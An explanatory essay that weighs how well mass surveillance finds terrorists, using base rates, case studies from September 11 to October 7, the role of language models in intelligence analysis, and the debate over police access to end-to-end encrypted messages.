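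Supporters of bulk collection have also argued that it could have prevented September 11. In early 2000 the NSA was listening to calls at an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen, some of them from a man named Khalid. This was Khalid al-Mihdhar, the hijacker the FBI would fail to find in 2001. He was calling from San Diego, but the NSA did not have his number and so did not know he was in the United States. A database of all American calls would have shown that he was. The Board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American telephone companies for records of calls to or from it.

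### Searches that start without a suspect

Some agencies have searched populations for people they did not already suspect, based on their characteristics, their behaviour or what they send. Figures on these searches come from very different sources. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court cited police figures in a 2006 ruling on the profile search that followed September 11. In 2015 *The Intercept*, an American news site, published NSA slides about SKYNET, a program that ranked Pakistani mobile phones by how closely their use resembled that of al-Qaeda couriers. For air passengers, *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the Austrian campaign group epicenter.works, quotes an official reply about Austria, and the European Commission has published rates for the whole EU. The German federal police count the reports of child abuse images they receive from technology companies.

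| Search | Screened | Flagged | Confirmed | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile search, North Rhine-Westphalia, from 2001 | about 5.2 million people | about 11,000 | no terrorists | German police |
| SKYNET, Pakistan | 55 million phones | 4,400 to 99,000, as implied by its error rates | unknown | NSA |
| Air passengers, Austria, early 2019 | 7,633,867 records | roughly 37,000 to 50,000 | 51 | Austria's passenger data office |
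| Air passengers, EU, 2019 | all passengers whose data states collected | 0.59% | 0.11% sent on to police after review | European Commission |
| Abuse-image reports, Germany, 2024 | unknown number of files | 205,728 | 106,353 relevant under criminal law | German federal police |

Because several of the September 11 hijackers had lived quietly in Hamburg as students, German police searched the records of universities, local registration offices and the register of foreigners for men aged 18 to 40 who were or had been students, were Muslim, and came from one of a list of mainly Muslim countries. The search identified about 32,000 possible "sleepers" across Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court noted that, as far as it could tell, the search had exposed no sleepers and led to no terrorism charges. It ruled that police may run such a search only when there is a concrete danger.

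The September 11 hijackers would have fitted the German police profile, so its sensitivity may have been high, but thousands of ordinary engineering students fitted it too. If ten sleepers had been living in Germany and all ten had matched, the police would still have had to investigate 3,200 men for each one they found. There may also have been no sleepers left to find.

The NSA tried to replace such crude criteria with behavioural ones in SKYNET, software that used signs such as overnight trips, frequent changes of SIM card and phones that only received calls. The agency had only seven known couriers, and its analysts trained the model on six and tested whether it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 randomly chosen phones. When the threshold was set to miss half the couriers, the false positive rate was 0.18 per cent. Training on more suspects' phones reduced it to 0.008 per cent.

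Among 55 million phones, those rates mean that about 99,000 and 4,400 innocent people are flagged, although the second rate is lower than the one in two of Rudmin's three cases. If there were 1,000 couriers, about one in 200 phones flagged by the first version would belong to a courier, and about one in ten flagged by the second. The estimate of how many couriers the model misses is very uncertain because it depends on a handful of men. The person with the highest score was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work included interviewing al-Qaeda's leaders. A journalist who travels to meet militants has much the same phone records as one of their couriers. It is unknown whether anyone acted on the ranking.

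In 2008, the National Research Council concluded that identifying terrorists automatically by data mining was neither feasible nor desirable as a goal, according to a passage quoted second-hand in *NRC Report*, a post on the blog The Noisy Channel. One reader of the blog illustrated the difficulty with a farmer who buys fertiliser and a friend who hires a van. People do both all the time, and he suggested that even in hindsight nothing about the two men is unusual until the day they load the van. Another reader, who worked in the field, replied that analysts combine data mining with other intelligence to narrow a large body of data to a small part that someone can then search by other means.

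### Air passengers and images of abuse

Much of the work in Austria was sorting out false matches. The office received an average of about 490 hits a day. That makes 37,000 to 50,000 hits by the middle of May, depending on whether the count starts at the beginning of March or February. Staff confirmed 51 of them, or one in every 700 to 1,000. Airport staff intervened in 30 cases. These figures cover the system's first months. Booking records often lack a date of birth, so a common name can match many travellers.

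Across the Union, officials who reviewed the hits in 2019 discarded about four in five and passed on the rest. That is far better than Austria's figure, but the two measure different things. An official who passes on a name has decided only that the police should look at it, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on the system in 2022, did not define a correct hit, as Wernick and colleagues point out. Most importantly, a match with a police database finds someone the police already know about, such as a fugitive with an arrest warrant. Only the secret criteria can find someone unknown to the police, and the published totals do not separate these hits from database matches.

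Austria's system wrongly flagged about one passenger in 200, while Finns surveyed by the same researchers would have accepted 26 in 200 on flights. But some of the survey's scenarios put several real criminals among 200 passengers, whereas at the Austrian rate only about one group of 200 in 750 would include a confirmed match. The researchers also left out criminals whom the system misses, and they suspect that people who knew of such failures, for instance after an attack, would question the screening more.

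Reports of child abuse images have a far better yield. Companies such as Google and Meta compare the pictures that users upload with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, and use software to recognise new ones. They send what they find to an American clearing house, which forwards the German cases to the federal police. In 2024 about 52 per cent of those reports were relevant under German criminal law. The other 99,375 were not, and in each case strangers had looked at somebody's lawful pictures or messages.

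Terrorism searches fall far short of 52 per cent. Sharing illegal images, like card fraud, is much more common than terrorism, and a flag is easy to check by opening the file. A copy of a known illegal image is also hardly ever in an innocent person's account by coincidence. Most of the people reported are presumably unknown to the police, so mass screening can find new offenders when the offence leaves such a specific trace. The figure does not measure how many abusers the police identified, since the sender may be a teenager sharing a picture of himself or someone who forwarded a tasteless video. It also does not measure how many images the companies miss, including those in encrypted messages they cannot scan.

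### The British case for bulk powers

David Anderson, then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, reached a more positive conclusion about the British agencies' bulk powers than the American Board did about call records. In 2016, while Parliament was debating a new surveillance law, he and a small team with security clearance studied about 60 cases supplied by the agencies and internal documents. Anderson found a proven operational case for intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring communications data in bulk and holding large personal datasets, and a distinct but not yet proven case for hacking in bulk. He thought bulk interception was essential because terrorists and criminals had become better at evading traditional methods, and because internet messages take unpredictable routes. He concluded that targeted interception, informants and commercial security products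 could not replace it, even in combination.

Anderson took the American findings seriously but saw differences between the two countries. The NSA used only about 300 seed numbers in 2012, whereas MI5, the British domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use its bulk communications data in 2015. The British also kept the data for one year, while the Americans kept it for five. Heavy use suggests that officers found the data convenient and often helpful. It is weaker evidence that they used it to find previously unknown suspects, since an application may well concern somebody already under investigation.

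The government's published case for the law includes an example of finding suspects whose names the agencies did not already have. According to the government, intelligence showed in 2010 that al-Qaeda's leaders were sending operatives to Europe to prepare attacks, and that these operatives would communicate in a distinctive way. GCHQ and its foreign partners searched bulk data for that pattern, and over several months the search led to arrests in several countries. Nobody outside the agencies can verify this account, but the arithmetic allows this kind of success because the analysts already knew what to look for and innocent people hardly ever produced the pattern. SKYNET's designers, by contrast, had to guess such a pattern from data on seven men.

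### Successes and failures that stay hidden

An agency may have successes that it cannot publish. The inspectors general's list of Stellar Wind's successes is entirely blacked out, according to Techdirt. Secrecy is a less persuasive explanation for the Section 215 programme, because the agencies could show the Board their secret cases and had every reason to choose the best. Poor record-keeping may also hide successes. Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, told the inspectors general that it is very hard to measure a programme's effectiveness without tagging the leads it produces, according to emptywheel's commentary on their report. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA, told them that Stellar Wind had helped to show that terrorist cells were not embedded in the United States to the extent that people had feared. That would have been valuable to know in 2002, but nobody had measured how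 likely the programme was to miss a cell.

Deterrence leaves no record. A plotter who assumes the state monitors telephones may send messages by hand, which slows him down and gives analysts nothing to find. The Section 215 programme was secret until 2013, so before then it could deter only people who already suspected something like it. Travellers know about passenger screening, and some criminals may avoid flying because of it, but no agency can count the journeys they did not make.

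The call-records programme gave no advance notice of the subway plot, of the man who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or of the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. The Board cited these cases in reply to officials who had compared the programme to a burglar alarm or a fire insurance policy, worth having even if nothing has happened yet. Three misses do not prove that the programme was useless, because a programme that detected half of all plots would miss three in a row one time in eight. But one that detected nine in ten would miss all three only one time in a thousand. This rough estimate leaves out any plots that never became public.

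## When agencies collect more than they can analyse

Flagging a person helps only if someone then investigates them. An agency with too few investigators can collect evidence of a plot, flag it correctly and still investigate too late to stop the plot.

### Leads in a queue

In the example of 330 million residents, the computer search flagged about 330,000 people, 990 of them plotters. Suppose it produces such a list every year, and the government has 10,000 investigators who each close 20 cases a year. They can check 200,000 people, or about 60 per cent of the list. If they choose names at random, they investigate about 600 of the plotters and leave the other 390 among 130,000 unchecked names.

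Next year's list adds to the backlog, which reaches about 390,000 names by the end of the third year. A plotter whose name goes to the bottom will then wait nearly two years to be investigated. Investigators would start with the names that look most urgent, but this helps only as far as they can tell from the file which names are urgent.

Leads can wait even when an agency has enough people to handle them, because leads arrive irregularly. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, if a single team needs a day for the average lead and is busy 90 per cent of the time, a new lead waits nine days on average before anyone opens it. If the team is busy 99 per cent of the time, the average wait is 99 days. Waits are much shorter when many investigators share one queue, but if only a few people at an agency read a particular language, the others can't take on their work.

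Kaplan (2010), in *Terror Queues*, applied queueing theory to undercover work. In his model, plots are the customers and agents are the servers, but the plots are hidden, and any that agents don't find in time end in attacks. He supposed that plotters start 100 plots a year and need a year to carry one out. He also supposed that 30 agents look for these plots and need three months to break up each one they find. On average, half the agents are busy with a plot, half are searching, and they stop 60 of every 100 plots.

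False leads make the overload worse, because an agent who is following an innocent man isn't searching for new plots. Kaplan illustrated the effect with Israel, where suicide bombers carried out an average of 19 attacks a year between 2000 and 2007 and the security services stopped about 66. The number of agents is secret, so he assumed there were 50 teams. He also assumed that nine in ten leads were false. On those assumptions, 37 teams are following false leads at any time, four are following real plots, and only about nine are free to look for new ones. Kaplan points out that terrorists therefore have a reason to spread false information.

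The FBI's Guardian system, which tracks threats and suspicious incidents, received roughly 108,000 reports between July 2004 and November 2007, or about 2,600 a month. The FBI found that the overwhelming majority had nothing to do with terrorism (Kaplan, 2011, *Operations Research and Intelligence Analysis*).

### How far a queue explains September 11

Officials who had worked on al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 11, 2001 often said they had been short of staff. Witnesses told the Joint Inquiry, a congressional investigation, that the agencies had not learned more or arrested more terrorists because they lacked money and people. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, wished he had had 500 analysts working on threats from Osama bin Laden instead of two. His remark appears in *The System Was Blinking Red*, the chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report that covers the warnings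 of summer 2001.

The best-known example of a backlog is a pair of Arabic messages that the NSA intercepted on September 10, 2001. *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September* (Buncombe, 2002) reports that they passed between al-Qaeda associates in Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia. One said that the match was about to begin and the other that the next day was "zero hour". The NSA had rated them "high priority" but not "top priority", and did not translate them until September 12.

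Translating the messages immediately would probably have changed little. They did not mention a place or a kind of attack, and CBS News reported that the agencies were unsure afterwards whether the messages referred to the hijackings. Officials told CNN (2002) that they did not consider the messages actionable. The government already had many warnings like these. One report that June said that something "very, very, very, very" big was about to happen, and the president's daily intelligence briefings had included more than 40 articles related to bin Laden since January.

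The volume of data mattered less in the agencies' failure to find Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. On June 11, 2001, FBI and CIA staff met in New York to discuss al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS *Cole*, an American warship, in Yemen. An FBI analyst showed the criminal investigators on the case a photograph of al-Mihdhar. She had read NSA reports linking him to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, but believed she was not allowed to share them with the investigators. A CIA analyst in the room knew al-Mihdhar had an American visa, but nobody asked him about it and he did not mention it. Two days later al-Mihdhar obtained a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

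That summer a CIA official asked another FBI analyst to reread the old cables in her free time. On August 21 she found the one from March 2000 that reported al-Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, and she understood at once what it meant. Several people at the CIA had opened the same cable when it arrived and done nothing. The analyst who had shown the photograph wrote the request for a search, but she marked it "Routine", which gave the New York office thirty days to act. When an experienced investigator on the *Cole* case asked to join the search, she told him that the rules separating intelligence from criminal work forbade it. The 9/11 Commission found that she had misunderstood the rules.

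The lead waited in a queue because of the label someone had given it, even though an investigator who wanted the job was free to start. More staff alone would not have corrected that. The Commission thought that investigators with more resources, a very different approach and some luck might have found the two men, and that merely detaining them could have derailed the plan.

Overload fits two other missed warnings better. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, and proposed checking applicants' visas. The managers he addressed the memo to did not see it until after the attacks. In August, immigration officers in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a Frenchman who had been learning to take off and land a Boeing 747 although he knew little about flying. The FBI asked British officials for information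 about him, but the British had many other terrorism inquiries and did not treat this one as a priority. After the attacks they ordered an urgent search, and by September 13 they knew that he had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. The Commission concluded that senior officials would almost certainly have given the case intense attention if this news had come in August.

To recognise the September 11 plot, someone would have had to believe that terrorists might fly airliners into buildings. A supervisor in Minneapolis told FBI headquarters that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, and an agent there replied that this was not going to happen. The intelligence agencies had never seriously analysed a plot to pilot airliners. Between May and September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration gave airlines 27 special security briefings, none of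 which discussed suicide hijackings. National estimates make senior officials argue about a threat, but the agencies had not produced one on terrorism since 1997, according to *Foresight — and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report.

The Commission called this a failure of imagination. That explains why people in different offices looked at Moussaoui, the Phoenix memo and the summer's warnings without connecting them. But it can be too easy an explanation, since anyone can see afterwards what officials should have imagined. If they had taken every imaginable attack seriously, they would have had to investigate far more leads with the same two analysts.

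### Pearl Harbor and the trouble with signals

Sixty years earlier, American intelligence had been surprised in much the same way with far less data. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished between signals, the clues that pointed to Japan's attack, and noise, the clues that pointed elsewhere. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In one of them, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in Pearl Harbor, which now looks like an unmistakable warning. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and much other evidence suggested that Japan would move south or into Siberia.

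In Bayesian terms, such a message had a low likelihood ratio, because Tokyo might well have sent it without planning to attack Hawaii. Collecting more messages of the same kind would have added noise along with signals. Wohlstetter also found that bureaucracy delayed some clues and that secrecy kept others from the people who needed them. The agencies held the clues between them, but nobody at the centre combined them. In the foreword to her book, the economist Thomas Schelling warned of "a poverty of expectations", meaning a routine obsession with a few familiar dangers.

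Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that such failures will recur however governments reorganise their agencies, because evidence is ambiguous, judgments are ambivalent, and the reforms made after each disaster decay. He put most of the blame for major failures on leaders, writing that "authorities often hear but dismiss correct estimates". He was also sceptical of the usual remedies. Leaders have no time to hear every dissenting view, and requiring analysts to always assume the worst replaces old problems with new ones. In screening terms, that requirement lowers the threshold for an alarm and so produces more false alarms.

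Two stories show why dismissing a warning can be reasonable. A man who worked in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 reportedly said that people came to him every year predicting war, that he denied it each time, and that he was wrong only twice. He was nearly always right, but his advice was useless because it never warned of a war, just as a search that flags nobody never finds a threat. In May 1973, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, thought Egypt and Syria might attack, but they did not. When he worried again that October, he could no longer persuade his colleagues, and the attack came.

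An analyst who warns early risks her credibility, but if she waits for better evidence she may run out of time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which uses Pearl Harbor as its example, treats when to warn as a decision that depends on the signals so far, how fast the crisis is moving and what the analyst thinks her superior would want. More data make this decision easier only if they settle in time whether an attack is coming.

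September 11 only partly supports Betts. President Bush received a briefing on August 6 titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", but it contained no plan he could have acted on or dismissed. The most important failures happened several levels below him, among people who did not know what their colleagues knew.

### Warnings that agencies already had

After 2001 the United States created a centre where analysts from different agencies could see each other's reports on terrorism. On Christmas Day 2009 a Nigerian named Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. It failed to go off properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. Five weeks earlier his father had told officials at the American embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son was involved with extremists in Yemen. Officials entered the son's name in a database of about half a million people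 but did not put him on the much smaller no-fly list, and he kept his American visa. The NSA had separately found signs that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing a Nigerian for an attack.

President Obama's review found that the government had enough information to uncover the plot and that the agencies had mostly shared it, but nobody had connected the father's report to the intercepts. The analysts knew the Yemeni branch was dangerous but focused more on what it might do inside Yemen. This case is closer to overload than to disbelief, because the father's warning was one entry among half a million and no single person was responsible for following it up.

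On October 7, 2023, Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel had kept Gaza under close surveillance. According to The New York Times, Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's battle plan, which they called Jericho Wall, more than a year before. The roughly 40-page document described an attack much like the one that followed, but officers judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023, an analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

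Here the agency had collected, translated and understood the warning, so a shortage of analysts explains very little. The same newspaper reported that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios about a year earlier because it thought this was a waste of effort. By then, the belief that Hamas would not attack had limited what the unit collected as well as what its commanders accepted. On the night before the attack, commanders noticed unusual signs in Gaza, consulted each other, and concluded that Hamas was probably holding another exercise.

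The colonel's response was understandable, because the same officers had seen many plans and exercises that led to nothing, and an aspirational plan looks the same on paper as a real one. They could still have put more troops on the border for a few weeks, a small burden compared with what they stood to lose. The case for checking a doubtful lead is much stronger for a single detailed battle plan than for one name among 330,000.

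### What language models change

Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, distinguishes surveillance, which shows where people went and whom they called, from spying, which shows what they said. Computers made surveillance cheap long ago, but until recently a person had to listen to a recorded conversation to know what it meant. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can summarise an hour-long meeting in a page and sort millions of conversations by topic. Schneier expects governments to ask these systems to identify everyone who has discussed a particular subject or is plotting a crime.

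His earlier argument that data mining would not stop terrorists is compatible with this one. If a government wants to know who is planning to attend a protest, thousands of people will say so plainly, and a model that misses a tenth of them is still very useful. Finding three people planning a bombing is a different task with a far lower base rate. Ball (2026) writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the NSA's ambition to "collect it all" had exceeded its ability to analyse the data, and that existing language models could now do the analysis. Ball's main scenario also concerns protesters, whom the state finds through their social media accounts and group chats.

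Outsiders know little about how intelligence agencies use AI. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said they were using it for work ranging from "summarisation to ideation" and to find key information in large amounts of data. Privacy International, which collected this and similar evidence, concludes that agencies can probably also use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It notes that in 2025 the British government gave its fund for national security technology another £330 million over four years. The American government reportedly used AI that year to review the social media accounts of foreign students. This evidence shows that agencies use AI, but it doesn't include the number of plots found or missed.

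Agencies may also apply the models to messages they already hold. Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* quotes press reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's request to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans but was willing to let the NSA use its model on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That material would include messages collected under Section 702. Congress let the section lapse on June 12, 2026, but according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check*, surveillance under existing approvals can continue until March 2027. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using language models on such collections erodes the rules that protect Americans whose messages are in them.

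Faster reading would have helped with several of the failures of 2001. The NSA could have translated the September 10 messages within minutes. In April the CIA had begun analysing reports about a man called Mukhtar who seemed to be planning attacks, and in June it learned that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who was in fact directing the September 11 plot, was recruiting people to go to the United States. On August 28 a cable arrived identifying Mukhtar as Mohammed's nickname, but nobody connected the reports. A model with access to all of them could have done so that day, if the secrecy rules that kept analysts from sharing files had not also applied to it.

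A model that reads everything also produces more leads. If it reads a billion messages a day and wrongly flags one in a million, it will flag 1,000 innocent messages a day, or 365,000 a year. The 10,000 investigators in the earlier example could close little more than half of these. The backlog then moves from the people who read messages to the people who investigate leads, unless the model can also help to dismiss false ones. Kaplan's equations give a rough idea of how much this would help. The table keeps his Israeli assumptions, including 85 planned bombings a year, and changes only the time that teams need to dismiss a false lead, which he put at about three weeks.

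| Time needed to dismiss a false lead | Teams occupied by false leads, of 50 | Bombings carried out a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks, as Kaplan assumed | 37 | 19 |
| Half as long | 31 | 12 to 13 |
| A tenth as long | 13 | 6 |
| No false leads at all | 0 | 4 to 5 |

Halving the time it takes to check a lead frees only six teams, because teams that return to searching soon pick up new false leads. Checking leads ten times faster would stop about two thirds of the remaining bombings with no extra staff. Language models could plausibly speed up desk checks that much, but not watching a house or winning an informant's trust. The overall gain therefore depends on how much of the three weeks is desk work.

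Schneier concedes that the models also miss important things and get others wrong, but replies that people do too and that nobody can copy a person a million times. But a million copies of one model tend to make the same mistake. If one copy takes "the match begins tomorrow" for a remark about football, the others will too, whereas one of a hundred human translators might have questioned that reading. Models also sometimes invent facts or treat two people with the same name as one, and each such error creates a false lead that looks well supported. Plotters can use the same technology to write convincing decoys that waste investigators' time.

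A less obvious risk of summaries is that they can omit details that matter only in combination with other information. The cable about al-Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles seemed unimportant to the people who opened it in March 2000, because its importance was clear only alongside other cables about him. A summary written that day might have left the flight out, and an analyst who later read only the summary would not have learned of it. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping the originals and having the model reread them whenever new information arrives, which no human staff would have time to do.

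None of this would have changed the colonel's mind in July 2023. He had a clear and correct analysis from someone who knew the subject, and he disagreed with its conclusion. A model could have written the same analysis sooner and sent it to more people. But if it had also written one for every earlier exercise, its warning might have carried even less weight, as Elazar's did in 1973. Commanders might trust a system with a record of predicting surprise attacks, but Israel has suffered only two on this scale in fifty years.

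## End-to-end encryption and the dispute over police access

A language model can read intercepted messages quickly, but only if they have been decrypted. Billions of people use WhatsApp, iMessage, Signal and similar apps with end-to-end encryption, meaning that only the communicating devices hold the keys. The company that runs the service cannot read the messages, so neither a tap on a cable nor a court order to the company will produce their content. Governments have argued since the early 1990s that they need lawful access, which is the legal power and technical means to read protected data. Most cryptographers reply that any such means would also help criminals and foreign spies.

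### How two phones agree on a key

In 1976 the American cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Suppose Ann's phone and Ben's phone both use the public numbers 5 and 23. Ann's phone picks a secret number, 7, raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 23 and sends Ben only the remainder, 17. Ben's phone picks 3, does the same and sends back 10. Ann's phone then raises 10 to the power of 7, and Ben's raises 17 to the power of 3. Both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 14, which is their key.

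The two results agree because both phones in effect raised 5 to the power of 21, which is 7 × 3. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 17 and 10 but neither secret. With numbers this small, she could find the secrets by trying every possibility. Real phones use numbers so large that nobody knows how to recover the secrets in a useful time on an ordinary computer.

Signal's method, which WhatsApp also uses, adds to this in two ways. Each phone stores a set of public numbers on the company's server so that a friend can start a conversation while the phone is off. The phones also change the key with every message and delete old keys, so someone who steals a phone's keys today cannot use them to decrypt messages she recorded last month. This property is called forward secrecy.

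The server never learns anyone's secret number, but Ann's phone relies on the server to pass on Ben's public number. If the server sent its own public number instead, it could read Ann's messages and forward them to Ben without either of them noticing. Apps therefore let two users compare a long code calculated from their public numbers, though few people do.

An agency that taps the line still sees when a phone contacted the messaging service and how much data it sent, and the company may know who wrote to whom. Encryption also protects a message only while it travels between phones. Each phone has to display the message in readable form, and many phones copy their messages to an online backup whose keys the company holds.

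### Whether the police are going dark

In September 2014 Apple announced that it would no longer be able to unlock new iPhones for the police. A month later James Comey, then director of the FBI, said investigators were "going dark", meaning they had the legal authority to read communications but increasingly lacked the technical ability. He was mainly concerned with cases in which a judge had already approved a search.

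The usual reply is that agencies have more data than ever. In 2011 the law professor Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad called the period a "golden age for surveillance", because phones record their owners' movements and contacts in a way no detective could have in 1990. *Don't Panic*, a 2016 report from a Harvard group, made a similar argument and added that most companies would go on collecting readable data because their business depends on it.

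The total amount of data available to police can grow while encryption makes one valuable part of it unreadable. The dispute is about how often the remaining data can replace the lost part, and governments have measured this badly. The FBI told Congress that it had failed to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in one year. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted many of them more than once, and *The Washington Post* put the real number between 1,000 and 2,000. In its best-known case over a locked phone, the FBI asked a court in 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock the iPhone of a man who, with his wife, had killed fourteen people in San Bernardino, California. It withdrew the request after paying a contractor to open the phone.

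End-to-end encryption hinders mass surveillance much more than targeted surveillance. Police who suspect a particular man can seize his phone, hide a microphone in his kitchen or persuade his friend to show them the messages. A system that searches everyone's messages for an unknown plotter has none of these alternatives, and metadata rarely shows what people intend. Encryption therefore pushes agencies back towards people they already suspect. The four main methods of access differ in whether they would reverse that.

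### Storing a spare key

Under key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of every key and releases it when a court orders it to. The American government tried this in 1993 with the Clipper chip, an NSA-designed encryption chip for telephones. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split between two agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with a warrant could collect both halves of the permanent key, decrypt the call's key and listen.

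To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip refused to decrypt a call unless the block passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 possible values. A sender could generate random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with the equipment he tested. The receiving chip would then accept the call, and the police would unlock a useless number. That delay was too long for an ordinary phone call but acceptable for a file or an email. The flaw let people use the government's encryption at full strength without giving the government access. Few people bought the phones, and the plan had failed within a few years.

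Blaze and Diffie were among fifteen computer scientists who returned to the question in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2015). They argued first that storing keys would undo the good practice of deleting each key after use. Second, an access system would add complexity, because every new feature interacts with the others, and engineers could not test the system widely if its operation were secret. Third, a foreign intelligence service would find it worthwhile to spend years trying to steal the keys from whoever held them. They also asked which governments would have access, because if Apple could decrypt a message for the British government, the Chinese government would ask for the same.

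These arguments do not prove that a safe system is impossible, and the paper called on governments to publish a detailed design that others could examine. Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, offered one in 2018. The phone would store its own passcode, encrypted so that only the manufacturer could decrypt it. Police who had the phone and a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it. Ozzie pointed out that companies already guard a similar secret, the key they use to sign software updates. Critics replied that a company uses its signing key rarely and under tight control, whereas thousands of police requests a year would involve many more employees. Still, his design would have been useless for mass surveillance, because police would need to have each phone.

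The best evidence about concentrated targets comes from the telephone network. A 1994 law requires American phone companies to build their networks so that police can tap calls. In 2024 American officials found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several of these companies. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen call records and the private communications of some people in government and politics, and had copied information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service can use such information to learn which of its spies the FBI has noticed. That December, officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

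Salt Typhoon was only partly a failure of wiretap systems, since the hackers also exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment. In Greece, however, intruders in 2004 and 2005 secretly switched on the interception function itself in Vodafone's exchanges and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Neither case involved encryption keys, but both give good reason to doubt that companies can keep others out of an access system built for the police.

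### Adding a silent participant

In a 2018 essay for the website Lawfare, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, proposed a way to give police access without storing keys. The messaging service decides which devices belong to a conversation, so under a warrant it could add the police to a chat and tell the app not to show them. Each phone would then encrypt its messages for the police as well as for the other members. Levy and Robinson compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone wires.

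Secretly adding a police device to a conversation would leave the encryption's mathematics unchanged, but the app would have to deceive its user about who is taking part. In 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, objected that people could no longer trust the system to identify the person they were talking to. Everyone would also have to install an app capable of this deception, even if the police used it on only a few hundred people. WhatsApp and Apple have since begun publishing logs that let phones check whether the service is giving everyone the same keys for a user, and an added device might show up in those logs.

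This method is better suited to targeted surveillance than to mass surveillance, because the company has to choose a conversation and the police receive only messages written after they join. Levy and Robinson expected the details of any such scheme to become public, as Martin (2026) recalls in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. But they thought that criminals would not simply switch to another service, a prediction that later events have tested.

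### Scanning before encryption

Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's own device before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. Apple announced a version in August 2021. Each iPhone would have checked photos against the fingerprints of known abuse images before uploading them to Apple's online storage. Companies such as Google and Meta already run this check, but on photos that users have uploaded. After about thirty matches, Apple's staff could have opened the matching pictures and reported the user. Within weeks, programmers had found the fingerprinting software in existing iPhones and produced harmless pictures with identical fingerprints. Apple postponed the plan that September and abandoned it in 2022.

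*Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2021), a reply by many of the *Keys Under Doormats* team, argued that scanning everyone's phone without a warrant is bulk interception spread across every device. The phone cannot tell whether a fingerprint comes from an abuse image or a banned political cartoon, so whoever controls the list of fingerprints decides what is searched for. The public cannot inspect the list because publishing it would defeat its purpose, but offenders can study the software on their own phones until they know what it catches. The paper also warned that scanning software would give hackers another way into the phone.

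More than 600 scientists repeated much of this in an open letter to the European Union on 1 December 2026, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. They compared scanning before encryption to "installing a camera in every living room" to detect domestic disputes. Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, had earlier dismissed such objections as misconceptions about how detection works.

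Client-side scanning is the only one of the four methods designed to search everybody's content, so it matters most for finding unknown plotters. But matching requires a copy of the material being sought, and investigators have no copy of a plot they don't yet know about. To find one, the phone would need software that judges what a conversation means, which would bring back the false alarms that follow from a low base rate. A plotter could also test a phrase on a spare phone before using it, which he could not do with a secret system at an agency.

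### Hacking the device

If police can take control of a phone, they can read its messages as the owner does. Some hacking tools work on a seized phone, while others, such as the Pegasus software sold by the Israeli company NSO, can infect a phone remotely, sometimes without the owner touching anything. All of them rely on flaws in the phone's software, so they may stop working when the manufacturer fixes those flaws. That makes hacking expensive and largely confines it to people the police already suspect.

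Hacking has its own risks for the public, because an agency that wants to use a software flaw has a reason not to report it. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disabled computers in British hospitals using a flaw the NSA had known about and a tool stolen from the agency. Cryptographers who oppose escrow mostly prefer hacking anyway, because it exploits existing weaknesses instead of requiring new ones.

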